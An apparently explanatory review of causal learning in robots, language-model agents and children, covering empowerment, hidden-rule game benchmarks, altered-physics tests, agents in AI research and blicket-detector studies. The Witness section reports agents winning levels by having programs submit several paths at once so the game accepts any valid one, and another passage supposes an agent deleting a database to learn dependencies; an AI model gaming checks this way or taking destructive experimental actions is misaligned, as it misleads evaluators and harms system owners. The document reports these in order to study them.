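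The robot performs the same sequence of movements on every block. The reward is −L(O|M), where O is the set of resulting motions and L(O|M) is the length of their shortest description under a model M that sorts them into two groups. The reward is high when the motions fall into two distinct groups, as they would if heavy blocks stayed on the floor and light ones rose. The robot then looks for a second experiment within each group. If all the blocks in a group have similar masses, any remaining differences in their motion must come from something else.

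The robot learned to lift blocks, which separated them by mass, and to push them gently, which separated spheres from cubes. Learning these skills took about 2.5 times less training than learning similar ones from a task reward. This comparison measures the robot's practice time, not the number of experiments needed to find a causal graph. Policies given the inferred properties as input also worked better with blocks of unfamiliar mass and size.

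This depended heavily on the researchers, who provided blocks with suitable differences and reset the scene after every trial. The number of experiments also doubles with each new property, because every group needs its own. The robot did worse when it received the curiosity reward and a task reward together, because the two conflicted.

### Does seeking control teach causes?

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposes that empowerment connects causal learning with reinforcement learning. She first made this proposal in a 2024 conference paper, *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, and developed it with Yiu, Allen and other colleagues in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025). On a widely held view in philosophy, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. An agent that seeks empowerment, meaning high mutual information between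 its actions and their outcomes, is therefore looking for causal relations. Yiu and colleagues conclude that an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that seeking empowerment leads to a more accurate model.

We can check the first half of this with the switches. If the agent knows that model A is true, setting X gives it 0.28 bits of control over Y, while in model C it has none. If it considers the two models equally likely, it can count on only 0.07 bits, because uncertainty about the model acts like noise. Finding out which model is true raises this to 0.14 bits on average. But if model C turns out to be true, the agent's estimate drops to zero, so "necessarily" is too strong.

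Yiu and colleagues tested whether people recognise controllable variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into another star. One always produced a star of the same size, one produced a size that matched the slot used, and one produced random sizes. By the formula, the second machine gives log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits of control over the size, and the other two give none. Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make an extra-small star. The right choice was the new slot on the second machine, which 46% of children and 81% of adults chose, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

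In a second study, each machine controlled either the size or the brightness of the stars and varied the other at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size.

People evidently notice which outcomes they can control. But most of these tasks asked for a particular result, and the controllable machine was the best way to get it, so anyone who understood the machines would choose it whether or not they valued control for its own sake. When asked which machine they would keep for play, 59% of adults still chose the controllable one, but children's choices were split about evenly among all three. It is therefore unclear whether a desire for empowerment drives children's causal learning.

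A more basic objection is that an agent can have control without understanding. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that an agent needs only a local model of how its actions affect what it senses to calculate its empowerment. Someone who knows what every button on a remote control does has all the empowerment the remote offers, but may know nothing about how televisions work. Empowerment also gives an agent no reason to study things it cannot influence, such as the weather. Yiu and colleagues reply that causal claims may concern interventions nobody can carry out, such as moving the moon to change the tides. This explains what the claims mean, but an agent that seeks control would still have no incentive to investigate them. Yiu and colleagues also acknowledge that neither theory yet describes formally how an agent builds a causal model from its actions.

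Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, tested empowerment on simulated agents that had to discover how the properties of flasks affected each other. At each step, an agent chose an intervention and decided whether to measure the result coarsely, moderately or finely. Finer measurements were noisier. The agents' scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well they recovered the causal graph in new tasks.

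| How the agent chose its measurements | How it chose interventions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Empowerment | 0.12 |
| At random | At random | 0.37 |
| Information gain | Information gain | 0.38 |
| Representational empowerment | At random | 0.51 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.60 |
| Representational empowerment | Empowerment | 0.70 |

Ordinary empowerment alone did much worse than chance because it always favours the finest measurement, which distinguishes the most outcomes. Representational empowerment, a new measure, captures how much changes to the agent's own model would change which goals the agent can reach. When the agent used representational empowerment to choose measurements, ordinary empowerment became the best guide to interventions. Seeking control can therefore help an agent learn causes, but in this test the agent first needed a good way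 of describing the world.

### Recent language-model and robot agents

Dai and colleagues used a language model to invent concepts for planning in simple grid worlds. The agent tested each concept by acting on plans that used it, and kept the concepts that made new goals reachable. It succeeded in 47% of new tasks in one world and 48% in the other, compared with 3% and 6% for a version that kept every reliable concept. Even with this selection rule, the agent failed on tasks that required placing objects next to each other, because the language model had never proposed a practice goal involving two objects.

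*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards for agents that learn from images or body sensors in simulated environments, including one with a robot arm. Rewards based on prediction error or uncertainty did best overall. Those related to empowerment did poorly when agents learned from images, perhaps because mutual information is hard to estimate from images.

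In a Minecraft-like game, the agent that explored using a combination of short-term and long-term novelty got the best result. It explored for five million steps without a task, then practised the game for 500,000 steps and scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to match the first agent's score. Including exploration, the first agent took more steps in total, so exploring first saves steps only if the agent can reuse what it learned for several tasks. The study measured success at tasks and did not check whether the agents' models had the right causal structure.

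### Costly, slow and irreversible experiments

An agent can easily take millions of steps in a game but not in a laboratory. Ness, Sachs and colleagues (2017) designed an active-learning method for protein networks because fixing the activity of a single protein is expensive. Even the best experiment may reveal little. At 0.073 bits per trial, learning one bit about the switches takes at least 14 trials, or 14 years if each trial needs a yearly harvest. An agent can rank experiments by expected information gain divided by cost, but a cheap experiment now may leave too little money for a better one later. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* describes COPEx, a 2026 method that plans several experiments ahead, accounting for budgets, varying costs and feasibility.

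Irreversible experiments are harder to deal with. Burda and colleagues' agents avoided dying in a game only if it was boring. It usually was, because dying restarted the game from a familiar scene. The real world does not restart, so an agent's experiments can do permanent damage. A software agent may learn a great deal by deleting a database to see which programs depend on it, and if it seeks only information gain, it has no reason to hold back.

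Simulators let an agent make such mistakes safely, but what it learns is only as accurate as the simulator. Empowerment offers some protection, since an agent that has damaged its surroundings has fewer outcomes left to choose from. *C-STEP* (2026) applies empowerment to the safety of mobile agents. But empowerment protects only the agent's own options, and an experiment can permanently harm people without reducing those options.

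## How well do language-model agents experiment today?

A language model that investigates an unfamiliar system has to think of possible explanations, choose experiments that would distinguish them, revise its views as results come in, and use what it has learned. A low score doesn't show which of these steps it did badly. Some researchers have therefore started giving models part of the answer and measuring how much their scores improve.

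### Games with hidden rules

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) built *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The screen shows a short string of characters, and the player presses single keys. In one game, a lily grows only where a rose has died. Many games have a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their limited moves. In one such sandbox, a player whose bridge is too short can find out that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length.

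Of the eight models that played all 70 games, Anthropic's Opus 5 won the most, with 50, and the weakest won one. At least one person won each game on the first attempt. A typical person wouldn't necessarily beat Opus 5, because this result required only one successful player per game, and many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts. *Schema* (2026) notes that the best model won only 40% of the games in the two hardest tiers. But Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into tiers by how hard models found them, so the low score in those tiers is partly a result of the sorting.

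Memorised knowledge probably didn't help much, because experts wrote the games for the benchmark and most of the games are private. Battleday and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, but no strategy advice. With the descriptions, it won 69 games instead of 18 and almost stopped using the sandbox, so its main difficulty had been finding the rules.

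*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When the game rejects a path, it highlights the cells that broke a rule, so different attempts can give different information about the rules. A program generated the rules for the test games and checked that each differed from the earlier ones, so models are unlikely to have read about them before, although it is possible.

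They tested 18 models on 17 private games with 20 levels each. A run ends at the first level the model can't solve within 300 actions, so the model never attempts the later levels. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, solved the most levels, at 24% each, or nearly five per game on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro solved slightly fewer levels in total but finished the game in 10 of its 85 runs, compared with two for Fable 5.

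Ning and colleagues also told two models the rules of eight other games. Here the score covers the first five levels and compares how many actions the model took with how many people took when they had to discover the rules. A model that takes twice as many actions as the people did on a level gets a quarter of the credit for that level.

| Model and benchmark | Without the rules | With the rules |
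|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, DiG-bench | 18 of 70 games won | 69 of 70 games won |
| Opus 5, Witness | score of 59.9 | score of 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Witness | score of 8.0 | score of 10.1 |

With the rules, Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs. General advice of the same length raised its score only to 63.6. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, gained almost nothing from the rules. It evidently had trouble drawing valid paths even when given the rules for them.

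Some failures come from the format of the input, not from how the agent experiments. When Ning and colleagues replaced their text drawing of the board with a raw 64-by-64 grid, Kimi K3's score on the private games fell from 24.6 to 8.7, while Opus 5's score hardly changed.

A model that is told the rules no longer has to propose, test or revise them. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) divides the task more finely, into noticing what one doesn't know, finding it out by experiment, turning the result into general knowledge, and applying that knowledge. In its tests in the video game Minecraft, even the best models succeeded only 26% of the time. Most models had the most trouble applying what they knew. The strongest were increasingly held back by failing to notice gaps in their knowledge, and an agent has no reason to run an experiment to fill a gap it hasn't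 noticed.

### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes 12 well-known physical laws, for example by raising an exponent from 2 to 3. If gravity were changed this way, doubling the distance between two masses would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. An agent that recited the textbook law would be wrong, and one well-chosen experiment would show it.

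The agent sets inputs such as mass or distance, sees the result, and eventually submits a formula. In the harder settings, the altered law is one of several equations in a larger system. The agent knows the other equations but sees only the system's final outputs, and has to infer the altered law from them. The table gives, for some of the 2025 models, the percentage of tasks in which each found the right formula, ignoring the values of constants.

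| Model | Easy law on its own | Hard law in a complex system | All 324 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 | 40 | 76 |
| o4-mini | 89 | 3 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88 | 3 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40 | 0 | 9 |

The last two rows give some idea of what training for reasoning adds. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model behind V3, and R1 wrote about ten times as much text per task as V3. But more text doesn't always mean a better score. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two thirds more than GPT-5 and got 51% of the tasks right. These figures don't show whether the higher-scoring models ran better experiments or were just better at algebra.

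Agents seem to be weak at updating on results, since even slight measurement errors sharply reduced their accuracy. An agent with exact results can reject a formula after one mismatch, but with noisy results it has to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate and which measurements to repeat. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran the benchmark on newer models, but without noise, so it could not test whether they handle noise better.

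Knowledge of physics still helps in NewtonBench, because the easy laws differ from the textbook versions by only one or two changes. An agent can start with the familiar law and look for what is different. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes the related argument that interactive physics benchmarks typically leave out the conceptual part of discovery, because they tell the agent which variables matter and change only the parameters of a known law. Its own worlds have unusual force laws, which the agent investigates by placing test particles and watching them move. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead varies how much the agent is told about the system in advance, to measure how much prior knowledge contributes.

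Agents have improved a great deal at prediction. The best agents struggled with most of the 120 simulated research tasks in *DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024). Expert scientists found the hardest of these tasks difficult but solvable. On the 26 long tasks in *EurekaBench* (2026), which come from real fields such as neuroscience and plasma physics, the strongest agents now predict about as accurately as the human scientists. They do much worse at producing mechanisms that support the 306 scientific insights it lists. *EurekaBench* attributes this to agents concentrating on improving their predictions.

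The gap between prediction and insight matters for causal learning because a formula for the flow of an ice shelf could fit all the measurements and still fail when someone changes a condition that was the same in every measurement.

### Do models explore enough?

An agent explores when it tries an option whose result is uncertain, even though another option looks better so far. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested models on simple slot-machine problems. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt had it reason step by step and gave it a ready-made summary of its past results.

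Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that models settled too early on whichever option had given the highest reward so far. The models could often describe the right strategy but didn't follow it. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more and follow the strategies they described more often.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that language models still explore poorly on three search tasks that are easy to explain and resemble familiar problems. In one, the model has to find the highest point of a hidden curve with a limited number of queries. A model that finds a hill early and spends its remaining queries near the top will miss a higher hill elsewhere.

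Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in NewtonBench when they gave models a tool for running code. The tool helped the weaker models, which could leave the calculations to it, but made the stronger models worse because they stopped experimenting too soon and used it to refine a formula of the wrong form.

On the DiG-bench levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49. This suggests that Gemini can explore about as efficiently as people when it succeeds. However, the comparison leaves out the many levels Gemini failed, where poor exploration would hurt its performance most.

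People and models can also choose experiments that have little chance of proving them wrong. Suppose an agent thinks that a machine accepts only even numbers, when it accepts any whole number. If the agent tries 8, 10 and 12, the machine will accept all three and the agent will become more confident in its mistake, whereas trying 7 would reveal it.

Ning and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves such choices. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 path puzzles, with one point for each level solved, half a point for finishing a game and a small penalty for each turn. They gave no reward for learning the rules. But an agent can rarely get far in these puzzles without working out at least some of the rules, whereas in the switch game it could earn full marks without knowing what caused what.

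On the private games, whose rules did not appear in training, the trained model solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67 before training but still only 7%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, didn't improve with the same training.

The gains carried over to some other tasks. On a test of choosing informative experiments, the trained model's first five experiments eliminated 2.3 percentage points more of the candidate hypotheses than before training. The model also chose tests that could refute its own hypothesis 6.1 points more often, but this difference could be due to chance. Scores on four outside benchmarks, including one on physics and one on breaking ciphers, rose by an average of 4.1 points.

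Ning and colleagues also tried giving extra credit to attempts that the model won while still holding a rule it had proposed. This worked no better than crediting every move in the game equally. They suspect that this sometimes rewarded wrong rules, since the model can keep a wrong rule for a whole game.

### Help from tools and test designers

Much of an agent's success may come from the software around the model. In the main Witness test, models could not run code. Ning and colleagues also tried Prime Agent, a system that lets a model write and run programs while it plays. With it, Opus 5's score rose from 30.6 to 68.1, and Kimi K3's from 24.6 to 48.0.

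They then looked at how the agents had won. In some levels, a program had submitted at least three paths in one turn, and the game had accepted whichever was valid. This can solve a level even if the agent doesn't know the rule. Without these levels, Opus 5 scored 55.3. It scored 4.4 when they counted only levels in which the model itself, not a program, had produced the winning moves.

The model contributed more than that last figure may suggest. Writing a program to test possible rules against the results is a sensible way to investigate, and human scientists do it too. Opus 5 also scored 30.6 without any code, so it can find rules by reasoning. But the whole system produced the high score, so we can't credit all of it to the model's understanding.

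Tools do not always help, either. Prime Agent with Opus 5 scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a well-known visual benchmark. Shortly afterwards, Battleday and colleagues tested it on the 20 hardest games in DiG-bench, where it did no better than Opus 5 without Prime Agent. The DiG-bench games have hidden goals and limited lives, which probably makes it harder to succeed by making many guesses instead of understanding the game.

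Some systems use the language model for only part of the task. *BoxingGym* (2025) describes each environment by a probability distribution over unknown quantities θ and a simulator p(y|θ, d), which gives the probability of each result y if the agent runs experiment d. In principle, this is enough to calculate the expected information gain of every experiment, as in the earlier switch example. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with this kind of Bayesian experimental design and uses numerical methods to fit models to the data. If such a system chooses good experiments and draws the right conclusions, the language model may have contributed mainly the hypotheses.

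The design of the test can also settle some causal questions before the agent starts. In NewtonBench, the agent sets the inputs itself, so no hidden confounder influences them. It also knows which quantities are inputs and which are outputs. With the two switches, this would be like being told that X affects Y and having to work out only how. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the relevant variables in each NewtonBench task are already known, and adds a genetic task in which the agent has to recover the network of influences. The ACED tests described earlier, which assigned causal roles to machine controls at random, also leave more of the causal structure for the agent to find.

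An agent may also fail because the answer is not in the data. When it stops making progress, the language model may be proposing poor hypotheses, or the observations may fit several laws equally well. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) argues that well-known automated research systems, including Sakana's AI Scientist and Google's AI co-scientist, don't check for the second possibility.

Its own test keeps one law fixed and changes only what the agent can observe. In the first setup the observations provably can't identify the law, and in the second they can. A good experimenter should reach a definite answer only in the second. An agent that gives the correct law in the first has guessed or remembered it, so a benchmark that scores only whether answers are correct would reward guessing and recall.

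### Agents in real research

The best measured example of agents doing real experimental work comes from AI companies, which use agents to help develop new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results:

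| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents always complete 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 24% to 45%, even though the agents had not improved. Task difficulty is a confounder, and the company can't adjust for it unless its records include how hard each task was. The real improvement is probably substantial, given how much the same companies' models have improved on other tests, but we can't tell how large it is from these figures.

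Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models. Monitoring is largely watching for patterns that precede trouble, which a passive predictor could learn to do from records, so the 79% success rate is weak evidence that agents know how to experiment.

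Repairing a broken system is better evidence. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Claude had to find which part was causing the failure, and testing the repair was an experiment.

Software is unusually well suited to such experiments because an agent can change one line, run the program again, compare the results and undo the change. This comes close to the ideal intervention in the theory, because the agent can hold everything else constant. It can also repeat the test many times with little effort. An agent that does well under these conditions might do much worse in a hospital, where experiments are slow and often irreversible.

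People still choose which tasks to delegate and usually decide what counts as success. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours required human intervention. The report's success figures excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they were.

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the report examined. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about how to train the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents are therefore no longer limited to running experiments that people have thought of, at least in this field.

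Faster research at these companies is also evidence that their agents are useful, but it is weaker evidence about how the agents work. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment. Agents could speed up research by writing ordinary code faster, without getting better at finding causes.

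*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents still struggle to do research without a clearly defined goal. The paper describes this finding as tentative, and tests of more cases and newer models are planned. Such results may date quickly because the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

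## Do children learn causes in a way language models do not?

Young children learn a great deal about causes before they can read, so they are a useful comparison for language models, which may have learned any given causal fact from something a person wrote. Alison Gopnik, who also proposed the link between empowerment and causal learning, thinks children discover new causal truths in a way that language models do not.

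### Language models as libraries

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) compares language models to writing, print and library catalogues. All of these let people use what others have found out. A language model also reorganises the information, much as a market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is getting help from millions of earlier letter writers.

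People and other animals can also act on a changing world, build new models of it, and revise those models when the evidence goes against them. If nobody did this, there would be no knowledge for libraries to store.

The claims so far describe what language models do and where their knowledge comes from. The article also predicts that more data and computing power will not turn current designs into intelligent agents. One can accept the description but doubt the prediction, because a system may also learn from text how to run new experiments.

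The prediction is also fairly limited. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not find truths as people do, but they think existing systems are very far from doing so. In their 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to treat large models as agents in the making.

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes the same contrast as one between imitation and innovation. Unlike the causal parrots argument, it allows imitators to generalise a little. Someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. Innovation means going well beyond what anybody has passed on. Because the difference is a matter of degree, the prediction is hard to test without a task on which imitation and innovation would clearly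 produce different results.

### The blicket detector

Gopnik and David Sobel introduced such a task in 2000. Their blicket detector is a box that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets look no different from other objects. Since the box and the word are both invented, children cannot have learned from anyone else which objects will work.

One blicket is enough to turn the machine on under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires two together. A child therefore has to learn both which objects are blickets and what kind of rule the machine follows.

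*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that psychologists have used with children and adults. The experimenter first demonstrates the machine. In the conjunctive demonstration, no object turns it on alone, but one pair does. The experimenter then brings out three new objects, A, B and C. Neither A nor B turns the machine on alone. A and C together turn it on, and adding B makes no difference. The experimenter never tests C alone.

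Whether A is a blicket depends on how many blickets the machine needs. If it needs two, A and C must both be blickets, but if it needs only one, C activated it alone. The tests on the new objects fit both answers, so the learner has to rely on the demonstration. Four-year-olds tend to conclude that A is a blicket, which is right for a conjunctive machine. Adults tend to say that it isn't, because they still expect one object to be enough. According to Samiei and colleagues, researchers have found this weakness in adults across several cultures.

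The adults' expectation may be sensible in ordinary life, if most of the machines they have used worked that way. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) suggests that people explore widely while they are young and cared for, then rely more on what they have learned as adults. Children can consider unlikely ideas because they don't have to act on them to survive. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* notes that the wider evidence on children's flexibility is mixed, but cites one task in which the obvious answer was wrong and young children explored more than adults and learned the true structure better.

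### How children explore

In these tests the experimenter chose the evidence. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged four and five instead ran their own tests on a virtual detector with three objects, two of them blickets. Some had first seen one machine that clearly needed a single object to activate it and another that clearly needed two. The others had seen an ambiguous demonstration.

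On average, the children turned the machine on within half a minute and then kept experimenting for two or three more minutes. The experimenter encouraged this by asking whether they wanted to try anything else. An agent rewarded only for turning the machine on could place all three objects on it every time, which works under either rule, and never learn which ones mattered.

The children's experiments were often incomplete. Of those who had seen both rules, 71% collected enough evidence to work out the answer, compared with 32% of the others. An ideal learner who considered 11 possible rules would need about 3.5 tests on average, while the children who had seen both rules ran about 14 each and could tell blickets from other objects only some of the time.

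Some of the tests that seem wasteful make sense if the children were considering possibilities that the ideal learner ignored. For example, about two thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and 18% tested the machine with nothing on it. Kosoy and colleagues compared the children only with ideal learners, so their study doesn't show whether a language model would explore better or worse.

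### New uses for familiar tools

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested innovation and imitation with everyday objects. In one innovation problem, a person has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. People associate the ruler most with a compass, but the teapot would work. In the imitation half, participants chose the object that goes best with a compass. Guessing would score 33% on either half.

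| Participants | Chose the associated object (imitation) | Chose the object that would work (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

The children did better than every model on the innovation half. But the score rose from 9% for text-davinci-003 to 76% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released only a few months later, so the children's lead is weak evidence of a permanent limit on language models.

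The test also involves little causal discovery. Participants already know that teapots are round, and they never try anything out. The test measures whether they can apply familiar facts to an unusual problem, and those facts are all available in text.

### Early language models and the detector

*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) gave language models the blicket problem in words. The prompt described tests on a striped detector and a dotted one, then asked which one a new checkerboard detector resembled. According to a summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, by Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causal structure from such descriptions. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), the preprint of the article on tools, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik report that models also struggled when given the results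 of the children's own tests. The models did not choose these tests, so a poor choice of experiments cannot explain this failure.

GX-Chen and colleagues let models choose their own actions in a text game. A model could put objects on the machine or take them off for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify the blickets. With eight objects and two kinds of rule, there were 2⁹ = 512 possible answers. A program that always chose the most informative next step found the right answer every time. The table shows roughly how many answers were still possible, on average, when each player stopped.

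| Player | One blicket is enough | Both blickets needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative next step | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 65 |
| Random moves | 30 | 64 |

Conjunctive machines are also harder to investigate with random moves, so bias doesn't explain the whole difference between the columns. However, GX-Chen and colleagues then gave the models the ideal program's test results. With these, DeepSeek-R1 answered almost perfectly, so its main problem had been choosing experiments. GPT-4o improved but still did worse on conjunctive machines, which means it also had trouble interpreting the results.

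On the question about objects A, B and C, most models answered like adults rather than four-year-olds. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up this bias from text written by adults. They may be right about this task, but models do not copy every human bias. For example, people who hear an alarm and then learn that there was steam tend to keep suspecting smoke more than they should. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* tested more than 20 models on problems of this form and found that most did not make this error.

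GX-Chen and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They repeatedly asked the model for possible rules, discarded duplicates, and treated the rest as equally likely. The model then chose tests to eliminate as many rules as possible, and crossed off the rules that the results contradicted. For the three new objects, the list might include "C is enough" and "A and C are both needed", and putting C alone on the machine would decide between them. With enough rules on the list, models did as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones. Evidently they could reason about conjunctive rules but had not given them enough weight.

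### Newer models

Samiei and colleagues also gave their nexiom game, a version of the blicket task, to adults who chose their own tests. The table shows how often each player identified both the rule and the two objects that worked.

| Player | Both objects needed | One object is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
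| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |

Most of the models still had a strong bias towards single causes, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the top human players on conjunctive machines, but this comparison is very demanding because they selected the top group for its perfect scores. In the conjunctive games it solved, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for adults who succeeded. GPT-5's results come from only six arrangements of the objects per rule, each played four times, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

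The study also shows that acting can help people apart from the information it produces. Each adult who explored had a partner who watched the same tests and results, so both had the same interventional data. On conjunctive machines, 69% of the explorers identified the right objects, but only 45% of the observers did. Samiei and colleagues think that explorers benefit from being able to test their own ideas. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them identified the right objects.

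Alderete and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the standard task, and it solved every game under both rules. They had told it in the instructions that the rule would be one of these two kinds, much as Kosoy and colleagues had shown some of the children through demonstrations. Alderete and colleagues then made the task harder by changing the rule during the game without warning. At first A and B together turned the machine on, but after three successes only C did.

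Sonnet 4.5 gave the right final answer in 96 of 110 such games. In 12 of the 14 failures, it stopped right after the third success, before it could have seen any sign of the change. When it continued, it almost always worked out the new rule. In a smaller test where the new rule required three objects at once, it was right in 80% of the games it continued. Extra software raised this to 100%. In a larger test, nearly all the improvement came from the part that guided the model through set stages, such as testing combinations and reviewing the evidence. Another part, which alerted the model to a possible rule change, mainly kept it from stopping too soon.

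Neither study included children, but both of these 2025 models did well on conjunctive rules, where four-year-olds had the clearest advantage over adults. The failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4o on this task therefore did not reflect a limit of language models in general. More capable models have appeared since 2025.

### Training or a difference in kind?

If a failure comes from how a model was trained, different training should reduce it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which the player must discover a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers. The 11 models mostly proposed sequences that fitted their current guess, as people often do. Telling the models to try something opposite to their last example, or to look for a rule and its opposite together, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

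They then trained Qwen3 models on tests produced under the instruction to think in opposites. The training examples contained the choice of the next test, not a final guess at the rule. The trained models also did better on the blicket task, which they had not practised. Prompting helped even more. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 57% of blicket games normally and 86% when told to think in opposites. Some other models gained very little, but the improvements support the view that these failures reflect training and search habits rather than something a language model cannot do.

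Another reply to Gopnik's view is that AI agents now act and receive feedback. Farrell and colleagues emphasise that people rate the models' answers, so what the models learn still comes from human judgement. But when an agent changes a program and the program crashes, the agent learns something that no person needed to know already. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik themselves count reinforcement-learning systems that act on the world and build models of it among those that seek truth. By that standard, a language model trained on the results of its own actions does more than pass on what people know.

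The evidence only partly supports this reply, because an agent can act on a system without coming to understand it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents could experiment freely on simulated biological networks that contained a hidden fault. They often repaired a network without identifying the fault, sometimes even after obtaining the evidence they needed to identify it. *CausalGame* (2026) likewise found no agent that reasoned reliably about causes in its games.

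The good blicket scores do not refute the prediction by Farrell and colleagues either. That prediction concerned simply enlarging existing designs, whereas GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also went through reinforcement learning. But this additional training makes the prediction less relevant to the systems that companies now build.

People, too, learn most causal facts from others. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have tested it themselves. Gopnik agrees that children rely heavily on imitation and on what people tell them. They even copy steps that have no effect, which suggests that they often pass on a procedure without understanding why it works. So getting causal knowledge from text is not evidence of an inferior kind of mind. But none of this shows that language models can discover anything new.

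Children may still search more widely when nobody has told them which rules are possible. In GX-Chen and colleagues' three-object games, models explored less when one object was enough, whereas the children in the 2022 study explored about equally whether or not one object was enough. Those children also repeated tests that had already worked, which is unnecessary if the rule never changes. In the games where Sonnet 4.5 stopped too soon, one more repetition could have revealed the change. Researchers could test whether children have an advantage by giving them and current models the same machine, without listing the possible rules, and letting the rule depend on order or change partway through.

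## Can a model learn what actions do from mostly passive video?

Some AI researchers train models first on video and then on recordings that include an agent's actions, partly because video is plentiful and such recordings are scarce. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the two kinds of data as complementary. A model can learn from video alone how scenes usually develop, and it can learn from recordings with actions how scenes respond to what an agent does.

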